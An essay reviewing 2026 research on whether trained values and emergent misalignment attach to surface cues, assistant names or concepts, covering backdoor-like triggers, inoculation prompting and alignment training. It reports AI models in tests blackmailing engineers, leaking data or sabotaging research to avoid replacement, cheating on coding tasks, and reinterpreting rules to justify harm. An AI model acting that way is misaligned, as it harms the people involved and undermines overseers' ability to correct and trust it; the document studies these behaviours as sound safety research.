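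A small calculation suggests why the order of training matters. Let $G = 1$ when the prompt contains the cue and $G = 0$ otherwise, and let the log-odds of a misaligned answer be $b + gG$. Suppose the model starts with $b = -6$ and $g = 0$, and that fitting the bad examples requires log-odds of 3. If every bad example contains the cue, training raises $b$ and $g$ by equal amounts. Harmless examples without the cue affect only $b$.

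| Training | $b$ | $g$ | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad examples only | −1.5 | 4.5 | 18% | 95% |
| Bad and harmless examples mixed | −6 | 9 | 0.2% | 95% |
| Bad examples, then harmless ones | −6 | 4.5 | 0.2% | 18% |

In the mixture, the harmless examples keep $b$ low, so $g$ has to grow until it fits the bad examples by itself. Mixing therefore teaches the model to rely on the cue. When the harmless examples come after the bad ones, no bad examples remain to raise $g$, and the lower $b$ also reduces misalignment when the cue is present. To lower $g$, developers would need harmless examples that contain the cue, such as secure code in the same template.

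The numbers are invented, and real models are less regular. On some questions, when the cue was present, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further. Six training runs at each of three shares confirmed that this pattern was not noise.

### Whether the cue is a word or a meaning

The cue can be a concept. The poisonous recipes were for fish dishes, yet a question about making money in the maritime industry drew misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. In a clearer case, from *Story Imprinting* (2026), GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful person who starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. In later conversations, the model gave harmful advice 16% of the time after a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained without those 100 stories did so 0.9% of the time after an insult.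 The insults and the bad advice differed from story to story, and the test used new situations, so the trigger could not have been a fixed phrase.

Inoculation prompting can produce cues that depend much more on wording. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, then leave it out when they use the model. Dubiński and colleagues applied this technique to data in which 90 answers, all in an unusual format, matched details of Hitler's life. After training without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but close to 100% of the time with it.

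The name also reappeared under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and under prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Since reversing the instruction's meaning did not remove its effect, the effect must depend largely on the wording. But the pattern was inconsistent. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the name in up to 90% of answers in some models and in none in others. With a different inoculation instruction, only close copies of that instruction brought the name back.

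*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains inoculation by what a training example implies about the assistant's character. A child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act, not to bully. Similarly, writing insecure code because a user asked for it doesn't suggest that the assistant is malicious. This explains why inoculated models behave well by default, but not why an instruction to avoid unexpected characters would make a model adopt one. A model that had inferred only "this assistant plays odd characters on request" should follow that instruction.

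Training a model on its own answers, which makes supervised fine-tuning more like reinforcement learning, can weaken the cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to follow an instruction to give false answers to trivia questions. Repeating the instruction later produced misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, instructions with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning had no effect. Qwen3-32B did not show the same improvement.

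The other change was adding written reasoning to the examples. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this lowered misalignment under the repeated instruction from 6.3% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues also compare the 3.1% with an 18.4% rate from an earlier run, but that run used answers generated without reasoning, so the drop from 6.3% is the fairer estimate. None of these experiments used RL.

### The same content in another format

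The subject and format of training data usually change together, so in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the format. They rewrote bad medical advice and statements of unpopular tastes as programming tasks, and rewrote insecure code as advice. For example, a false claim that a new exercise routine disqualifies someone from donating blood became a function that checks donors' eligibility. Changing the format reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average.

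Rewriting the examples may have changed what they implied about the assistant as well as their format, and this may account for some of the reduction. A wrong answer to a prospective donor misleads that person directly, while a wrong line in a function may be a careless mistake. Similarly, when a function returns "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos", the taste need not be the assistant's own.

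The models' activations also depended on format. For each fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues found the direction in its activations that separated misaligned answers from other answers. The table gives the cosine similarity between the direction from fine-tuning on medical advice and three other directions in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Training set compared with medical advice | Same content? | Same format? | Similarity |
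|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes, as chat | No | Yes | 0.80 |
| Medical advice, as code | Yes | No | 0.46 |
| Unpopular tastes, as code | No | No | −0.12 |

Sharing content and sharing a format both made the directions more alike, but format had the larger effect. Format may also explain some of the close alignment Nadaf found between directions, since all three of those datasets consist of advice. In another model, Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

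Li and colleagues could also predict, before any fine-tuning, where misalignment would appear. They ran the original model on the training prompts, averaged its activations, and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the average got more harmful answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and used the layer that gave the best fit, so predictions for a single prompt would probably be less accurate. In the advice datasets, but not the insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

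Harmful answers showed no such pattern when a prompt told the model to be evil, so Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil character. But their prompt told the model to play that character for every question, while a fine-tuned model might adopt it more readily the more a question resembles its training. The models that Dubiński and colleagues studied behaved roughly this way, so Li and colleagues' result counts only against a character that is always present regardless of cues.

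### Good values learned only in chat

Good values can also depend on the setting. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which models had learned to cheat on their training tasks and become misaligned more broadly. RL on chat conversations then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, without tools such as email or file access. In fictional tests where the model had such tools and a strong goal, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival system. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly failed to cover these situations, so the model fell back on behaviour learned in pretraining,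 rather than that the training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that in a small version of the safety training, misalignment in these tests fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

To widen the coverage of their RL tasks, most of which contained a harmful request, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to the prompts and made the system prompts longer and more varied. The user's request stayed the same, a human was always present, and the tools were never useful. Even so, the model improved faster on the agent tests than with the original tasks alone.

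If the model had learned the value as a rule about harm, tools it never used should have made little difference. The result suggests that the value was partly tied to the plain chat format, and that varying the format weakened the tie, much as random names did in Sokoban. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the varied system prompts may have caused the improvement. Some of them described circumstances in which the harmful request might seem acceptable, which could have taught the model to examine excuses more carefully. The effect was also modest. The researchers call the reduction substantial in the introduction, but in the detailed results they describe the improvement as small, though statistically significant.

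### The assistant's name

The same study found that, in a test built around sabotage in cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it gave the AI another, randomly chosen name. The model still misbehaved fairly often under the name "Claude".

Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on documents about Claude's constitution gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Adding training conversations in which the assistant gave good answers did not close this gap, and Claude Opus 4.5 still had it. The researchers infer that the model does not fully identify with Claude. It may have learned Claude's values as facts about someone else.

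The name effect has at least three possible explanations:

- **The word.** Safety training attached good behaviour to the token "Claude", so the behaviour weakens when the word is missing.
- **The character.** "Claude" calls up a character with certain traits, and any other description that called up the same character would work as well.
- **Fiction.** An unfamiliar name makes the prompt look like the opening of a story, and the model continues it with what AIs tend to do in stories.

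Kutasov and colleagues combine the last two explanations, suggesting that the model reads the scenario as a dramatic story and becomes detached from the Claude character. Stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misalignment even when they had nothing to do with blackmail, which fits both explanations. The gap between the "Claude" and "you" questions doesn't support the fiction explanation, because neither question sounds like a story.

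The name effect may not come from safety training. Web text from before Sonnet 4's training already described Claude as a harmless assistant, so a pretrained model might also write a better-behaved AI under that name. Researchers would need to run the same scenarios before and after safety training to show that the training tied a value to the name.

### Characters with changing names

Traits can also attach to a kind of character rather than to a name. In a second experiment, *Story Imprinting* trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half about helpful people and half about a contrasting type, such as dismissive people. The characters' names changed from story to story. When told not to do something, people of one type started talking about bees and those of the other about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals to check that neither was easier to learn. In ordinary chat, the model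 showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. A system prompt that made the model dismissive reversed the preference. The model had learned both habits and favored the one that belonged to the character it was playing.

A name can still help to define a character. In another set of stories, the helpers differed only in the university named on objects such as cups and diplomas, which the researchers filled in after the stories were written. GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of helpers from elite universities, such as Stanford and MIT, 49.6% of the time, and that of helpers from less prestigious ones 21.7% of the time. Each group included several universities, so no single name explains the difference. The names seem to have affected the model through what it associates with them, as the character explanation would predict for "Claude". However,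 these experiments taught new and mostly trivial habits, and a value reinforced over a long period under one name might depend more on that name.

Activations could also help compare the character and fiction explanations. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for features that made Gemma-3-4B act like an assistant, for example by offering help or mentioning that it is an AI. These features stayed partly active when a system prompt gave the model another identity ("You are ..."), but in the later layers they were absent when the model wrote a story. Claude's activations under a strange name should therefore look like those of a model playing a role if the name only changes the character, and more like those of a model writing a story if the name signals fiction. The comparison would be rough, because only two such features passed the researchers' filters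 in the last layer studied, and the roles were a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, not another AI assistant.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. Some prompts and even some natural conversations move the model away from that character, so an unfamiliar name might too.

### A new name with a full description

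A made-up name would separate the three explanations better. Suppose researchers call the AI "Tavrin" and describe its character in full, without using the word "Claude". In another condition, they omit the description but make the setting look like a real workplace, with routine messages and no hint of a plot. The table gives invented rates of sabotage under each explanation.

| Explanation | "Claude" | "Tavrin" alone | "Tavrin" with a full description | "Tavrin" in a realistic setting |
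|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The character | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Fiction | 20% | 50% | 50% or more | 20% |

If the fiction explanation is right, the description's effect depends on its style. A description that reads like an author's notes on a character could make the prompt seem even more like a story, while one that reads like product documentation could make the prompt seem real, so researchers should test both styles. If several explanations are partly true, the rates would fall between those in the table.

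Models can learn to link a behaviour to a made-up name from descriptions alone. In experiments by Berglund and colleagues, models that had only read descriptions of Pangolin, a chatbot that answers in German, sometimes answered in German when a prompt named it. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence that models learn about a character. But answering in German is a simple rule that a model could link to a name without any idea of a character, so the result doesn't show that a model would link a whole set of values to a new name.

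Telling a model that Tavrin is honest and never sabotages others is also close to an instruction, which the model might follow without any safety training. Researchers should therefore give the same description to a version of the model from before that training. The description would be drawing on values learned under the name "Claude" only if it reduced sabotage more in the trained version. Testing a current model would also require a harder scenario than the original ones. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in its tests, which leaves no room for a name to make a difference.

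## Training on reasons and on varied cases

A demonstration shows a model what to do in one situation but not why, so several rules can fit the same demonstration. Developers can reduce this ambiguity by giving the model the reason for the behaviour or by choosing examples that fit fewer rules. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere tried both, often to make models trained on conversations behave well as agents.

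### Two reasons for one taste in cheese

Suppose a model learns from example chats to prefer cream cheese to Brie. The chats could reflect a preference for affordable things, a preference for American things, or only a taste in cheese. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stated reason determines which of these a model learns in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two descriptions of how a model should behave, called specifications, with the same cheese preferences. One explained the preferences by affordability and the other by an attachment to America. The researchers generated documents about each specification and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on each set. Both copies then went through identical supervised fine-tuning on chats that expressed the cheese preferences.

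The two copies differed on subjects the chats never mentioned. One consistently chose more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the chats were identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

To test whether the documents alone had this effect, Li and colleagues gave other copies the documents and general instruction data but no cheese chats. These copies favoured the documented value less often than copies given both the documents and the chats.

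A calculation with invented numbers shows how a reason could change what a model learns from the chats. It treats learning as a choice among four rules and assumes that the affordability documents multiply the weight of the affordability rule by eight. The cheese chats then rule out having no such preferences.

| Rule | Before training | Chats only | Documents only | Documents, then chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
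| Prefer affordable things | 5% | 25% | 30% | 73% |
| Prefer American things | 5% | 25% | 4% | 9% |
| Prefer only these cheeses | 10% | 50% | 7% | 18% |
| None of these | 80% | 0% | 59% | 0% |

The chats raise the affordability rule by 20 points without the documents and by 43 points after them. The gap of 23 points is the interaction, the part of the effect that needs both. If $T$ is how often a model favours the value, the interaction is

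$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{chats}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured it in six models. An asterisk marks values whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
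| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

Only Gemma and Granite show the interaction for both values, and Gemma's America result is marginal. In three models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese chats than with them, so the models seem to have learned the value directly from the documents. Baines and colleagues had to rebuild some of the data and scoring, and they trained each version once, whereas Li and colleagues used four runs. A reason can change what a model learns from a demonstration, but at this scale the effect is small and varies from model to model.

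Even if the interaction were large, the model's values could still be attached to words. The model could have learned from the documents to favour anything described as "affordable". Test items that conveyed a low price without such words would distinguish a preference for low prices from a preference for the words used to describe them.

### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues also applied the method to harmful behaviour by agents. In their tests, a model in charge of a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example consisted of one question and one answer, with no tool use.

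The comparison method used the same kind of conversations with written reasoning but no documents. The table gives the rates of harmful behaviour that Li and colleagues reported, then the rates that Baines and colleagues measured when they re-tested the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, re-tested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
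| Neither | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

On Qwen2.5, the documents made a large difference in both sets of measurements. On Qwen3, the conversations alone produced most of the effect, and the documents' advantage shrank from 7 points to about 3 in the re-test.

The advantage may also depend on a small fine-tuning budget. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and raised the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many conversations to reach the same rate. But on Qwen3, fine-tuning on enough conversations with reasoning worked as well as the method with documents, and both brought the rate close to zero. A harder test might still show a difference.

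### A few examples against the documents

Baines and colleagues built a fictional task to test how strongly training documents determine a model's motive. In the task, a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by picking the cheapest crew or by following a charter that ignores price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice of crew. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

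That figure fell to 13% when 164 of those examples, or 2%, were replaced with ones in which the cheapest crew wins despite the charter. In chat, the model still recited the charter and said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before.

The reversal makes some sense because, as in the Deep Value Benchmark, examples that fit both motives could not show which one to follow. A good learner should therefore give great weight to the 164 examples that distinguished the two. This is risky when training data contains mistakes, as real data does. In the email tests, reversing 2% of the responses raised Qwen2.5's harmful behaviour from 6% to 31% with training on documents and to 65% without it, so the documents gave some protection.

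The training method also mattered. In another model, Gemma-4-26B, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after RL on the same task without written reasoning. When the researchers let the model reason first, its reasoning often discussed the charter, sometimes in phrases that could only have come from the documents, but it then picked the cheapest crew anyway. RL rewarded the choice regardless of the motive, so it may have strengthened whichever motive already drove most choices.

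Documents also helped less with rules that no fine-tuning example depended on. When the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but never depended on two of its seven clauses, charter documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The gain was smaller when the documents described these clauses in general terms instead of giving worked examples. Some of the apparent learning from reasons may therefore be learning from more demonstrations.

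### Rules, explained rules and longer rules

Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind each one, and the third divided each rule into many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour and what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, policy misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations.

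In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found no such advantage for explanations. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions containing the same five rules. One gave no reason for the rules, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived them from a commitment to America. They then used RL to reward the models for breaking the rule against harm whenever a request looked like a mathematics problem.

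After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the constitution-trained models to 60%. By step 120 the rates were about equal, and the reason behind the rules made little difference. A model trained without the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers just as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule.

The constitution-trained models still recalled their rules, but 92% of their harmful answers followed an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a stabbing weapon was small or a crime was not violent. The same was true of 34% of the original model's harmful answers. The models could reinterpret a rule stated in words, and giving a reason for the rule did not prevent this.

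However, the reason used in this experiment was poor. It was that avoiding harm would make the world trust American AI, which explains how a country benefits but not why hurting people is wrong. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution. Their result shows that adding a reason is not enough by itself, but a reason that explains why the harm is wrong might still help.

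### Correct actions with and without ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect of including reasons in the demonstrations themselves. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. They first generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved correctly. For a second dataset, they generated new responses with an extra instruction to weigh the ethics of the situation, then removed the instruction before training. In a third dataset, it was the user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave advice.

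| Training data | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near-test cases, correct actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Near-test cases, correct actions with ethical reasoning (about 30 million) | 3% |
| The same, enlarged to 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

All the responses to near-test cases avoided the harmful action, so the drop from 15% to 3% must come from something else in them. They included reasoning, but the best instruction also told the model to oppose deception, work openly and leave final decisions to humans. The responses may therefore have taught the model different values as well as explaining the same values better.

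Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of cases close to the test, although in the advice data the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The advice-trained model also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on cases close to the test, almost never blackmailed but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the test. The advice-trained model could not have learned from its data a rule about the test's format or the assistant's own position in it, so it must have learned something that giving advice and taking action have in common.

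The advice training could have taught the model a concept, such as the wrongness of coercion, or a habit of discussing ethics before deciding. In the blackmail scenario, the trained model wrote out its options, called blackmail a betrayal of basic principles and then accepted being replaced. If the model acts better because it writes those sentences first, the training may fail when it has to act without writing.

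In the final step of producing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19% (last row of the table), hardly lower than with no training. The rewriting did not change the users' questions, so the varied dilemmas accomplished little without better answers. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, but the rewriting could have changed the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

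### Documents and stories about good AIs

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave admirably. In the best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. The researchers don't know whether that emphasis on good mental health matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

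The improvement lasted through later RL, but that RL used only tasks designed to make the model less harmful. One reader discussing the LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* suspects that RL for helpfulness or ability would be a harder test, since a model may blackmail someone to be helpful. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. The constitution-trained models of Khursheed and colleagues did learn to cheat on such coding tasks, though they cheated about half as often as the original model on unrelated writing tasks.

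Documents about good AIs may also work for a reason unrelated to their message. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. Both sets included the AI's reasons. After further training in reasoning, the two copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. But they scored about the same on most conversation tests, usually at or above a copy trained on neither set. On tests of agents, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

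If stories of bad AIs help as much as stories of good ones, the model cannot be benefiting from imitating the characters or adopting their reasons. OpenAI suggests that both sets of stories made alignment questions more noticeable to the model, so it learned good behaviour faster in later training. However, the experiment left out safety training, and its documents described invented AIs, whereas Anthropic's also described Claude and its constitution. The result therefore limits what we can conclude from documents about AI in general more than it contradicts Anthropic's result.

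### Rewarding good traits

Most of these experiments changed documents or SFT examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, June 2026) studies RL instead. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues defined 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations that called for them in 12 domains. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They replaced 5% of a standard RL dataset with these conversations and compared the resulting model with a baseline trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on standard data alone. For another model, the trait conversations were all about health.

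| Conversations added | Tests improved | Average gain | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | 44 of 53 | 9.1 points | 30 | 3 |
| Health only, tested on other subjects | 17 of 19 | 11.3 points | 14 | 1 |

The health-only model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Those tasks share little vocabulary with medical conversations, so a value tied to medical wording would not explain the gain. On a general test of misalignment, the same model improved by 3.7 points, which was not significant.

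Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the all-domain conversations with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, while the model trained with the trait reward improved on seven, so exposure to the topics alone was not enough to produce the improvement.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the baseline model refused 13.2% of the time and the model trained on trait conversations from all domains refused 23.9% of the time. In everyday chat, the rates were 1.5% and 2.7%. When the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests, by 11 points on average.

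However, seven of those 20 tests measured the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 6 points. The gain was close to zero on a test of deception in written reasoning (−0.3 points) and a test of scheming (+0.2), so any overall gain on those two came from cases where at least one model refused. The coding result is more reliable, because refusals fell there and the gain without them was still 22 points. On 16 tests drawn from real user conversations, the average gain with refusals included was 3.6 points, well below the average for all 53.

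### Weighing the explanations

Some of these results could be explained by graders that reward ethical-sounding language. A model trained on criteria for truthfulness may learn to sound truthful, and an automated audit may score careful explanations too highly. That would fit the larger gains on the trained traits. It does not explain the drop in cheating on impossible coding tasks, where a program can pass the tests only by cheating. It is also a poor explanation for the drop in blackmail, because blackmail is an action rather than a way of talking.

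More varied data helps in some cases. Detailed subrules worked better than bare rules, and adding unused tools and longer system prompts to Claude's safety training improved its behaviour as an agent. In the toy calculation about honesty and formality, it took examples that separated the two to correct the model. But variety cannot be the whole explanation, because the same advice questions worked well with some answers and badly with others, and training on health alone improved behaviour in other domains.

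The idea that training changes the model's picture of the assistant's character explains the widest range of results. It explains why stories about calm, kind AIs reduced blackmail and why good conduct in medical conversations carried over to code, much as training on insecure code led to bad conduct elsewhere. One participant in the LessWrong discussion describes such training as pointing to human values that the model already represents from pretraining. The main evidence against this explanation is OpenAI's finding that stories of bad AIs often worked as well as stories of good ones. But those stories described other AIs, so the model may not have taken them as descriptions of itself.

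The effects of training on reasons are hard to separate from those of training on character, because an assistant that explains why it won't blackmail anyone also shows its character. The cheese experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of reasons. The two copies of the model were trained on different but equally favourable explanations of the same taste, and the content of the explanation determined how each copy generalized. Variety in the training cases or an ethical tone would not predict this difference. However, the documents containing the explanations may have taught the two values on their own, without the cheese training.

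Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the advice questions and recommendations fixed and varying only the accompanying text. One set of answers would give the relevant reason, another would give an equally thoughtful reason from a different dilemma, and a third would express good character without giving a reason. If the mismatched reasons reduced blackmail as much as the relevant ones, the model would have learned to talk about ethics, or to be the sort of assistant that does, without learning why the recommended action was right.

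## Does attachment to a concept make a value transfer?

Developers care what a value attaches to mainly because they want it to hold in situations that training did not cover. Further assumptions are needed to conclude that a value attached to a concept will hold there or that one attached to words will fail, though both seem natural to expect.

### From words to failure

The argument that word-bound values will not transfer has three premises:

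1. Fine-tuning attaches values to surface features of the training examples.
2. New situations lack those features.
3. Without those features, the value no longer affects what the model does.

If all three held without exception, trained values would lapse in every new situation, but each is only partly true.

Whether training attaches a value to surface features depends on the data. Random names made the Sokoban models less attached to four words, and RL on health conversations reduced cheating on coding tasks, though the two shared little wording. Many values probably attach to both a concept and a surface feature.

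New situations also often keep the old features. Most people who want help with a scam will describe it in ordinary ways, and a company can put the same assistant's name and instructions in every prompt. Let $q$ be the share of deceptive requests that use familiar words. The earlier formula for a value attached to both wording and concept gave refusal rates of 95% for familiar words and 73% for new ones, so the overall rate is

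$$0.95\,q + 0.73\,(1-q)$$

which is 93% when $q = 0.9$. But people who want to get around a refusal choose their words for that purpose, which pushes $q$ towards zero. Working as an agent, with tools and long tasks, changes the format too. The features therefore tend to change in the situations where a lapse would do most harm.

A missing feature doesn't necessarily disable the value either, because a model that reasons in writing may supply the feature itself. When a seller asks it to "tidy up" a phone's history, it might write "this would deceive the buyer", which includes the word its refusals depend on. This works only if the model recognises the deception and its reasoning guides its choice. In the crew-assignment experiment, models trained by RL discussed the charter in their reasoning and then ignored it.

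The argument applies equally to bad values. If a model is misaligned only when the prompt contains a cue from training, its bad disposition mostly failed to transfer. This protects most users, but it also means that ordinary tests miss the problem.

### From a concept to success

A concept-bound value leads to the right action in a new situation if four conditions hold. Training must have picked the intended concept ($I$), the model's version of the concept must agree with ours about the case ($A$), the model must notice that the concept applies ($N$), and no other aim may outweigh the value ($W$). The probability that all four hold is

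$$P(I)\; P(A \mid I)\; P(N \mid I, A)\; P(W \mid I, A, N)$$

If each factor is 90%, the product is about 66%. A model can fail any of these conditions in a new situation and still have a low $S$ and a high $C$ on requests like those in training.

A value can attach to a concept other than the intended one. Suppose a model is trained to be honest, but every lie in the training examples would also cost the customer money. The model may instead learn never to cause a customer a loss. It would then tell a buyer that an overpriced warranty had sold out when it hadn't, because the lie saves the buyer money. Rewording the request would not change this, because the value is attached to the concept of customer loss rather than to particular words.

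The model may have the intended concept but apply it differently from people in unusual cases. *Reasons not to trust AI* calls a concept like this "alien". Its main evidence is that models are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which exploit features that people may find meaningless or fail to see.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a simpler example in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Minecraft, it repeatedly walled other players into a small box to "protect" them. The anecdote comes from a social media post, and the same behavior could also come from an ordinary idea of protection and a clumsy plan.

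A phone seller asks an agent to delete the obsolete columns from a spreadsheet before the product listings go online. One of those columns holds the phones' repair history. The agent would refuse to hide a repair from a buyer, but it recognises this only as a request to tidy a file.

**A stronger aim.** A sales agent may recognise a lie, judge it to be wrong, and tell it anyway to meet a monthly target.

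When a model fails to act on a value, it may not have recognised that the value applies, or it may have given another aim more weight. These explanations can be hard to tell apart. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chatbots have encouraged users' delusions in long conversations, although the same models call this harmful when asked in the abstract. They suggest that a model may lose access to that knowledge several hours into a conversation, or that it may be pursuing something else, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction. An experimenter could copy such a conversation midway, ask the model in one copy whether its last reply was good for the user, and let the other copy continue. If the model answers "no" in the first copy and keeps encouraging the delusion in the second, it probably recognised the harm and gave another aim more weight.

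Greater ability would correct only some of these failures. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that intelligent agents correct their own incompetence but not their own values, because incompetence stops them from getting what they want. A more capable model will more often notice that a column contains repair records. But if it has learned to avoid losses rather than to be honest, lying about the warranty achieves its goal, so it has no reason to change. A model that also aimed to do what its developers intended would be an exception, because it would treat having learned the wrong concept as a mistake.

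### How far trained values carry

Tests of transfer differ in how far they go from the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a similar design, seen from a familiar angle, is only slightly out of distribution. The essay compares most evaluations of language models to this case. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is much further out of distribution, and so is running the world for a model trained as a chatbot.

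*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested how far a political shift from fine-tuning transfers. The researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a separate gender-bias task. The ideological shift weakened as the questions moved further in meaning from the training data, but it still affected the gender-bias task.

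We would expect a gradual decline if the value attached to something like a political outlook, which is more relevant to some questions than to others. But questions closer in meaning usually also share more words, so shared wording could explain the decline too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions that are close in meaning but use different words, and questions that use the same words but are about something else.

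The same study also used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach models claims about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on downstream tasks stayed the same. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on beliefs presented as facts.

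The two kinds of training covered different subjects, which may explain some of the contrast. A belief also needs a value before it leads to action. A model that comes to believe doctors overdiagnose has a reason to recommend fewer tests only if it already cares about avoiding unnecessary treatment. Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution, which did reduce blackmail, described how an assistant should act as well as facts about the world.

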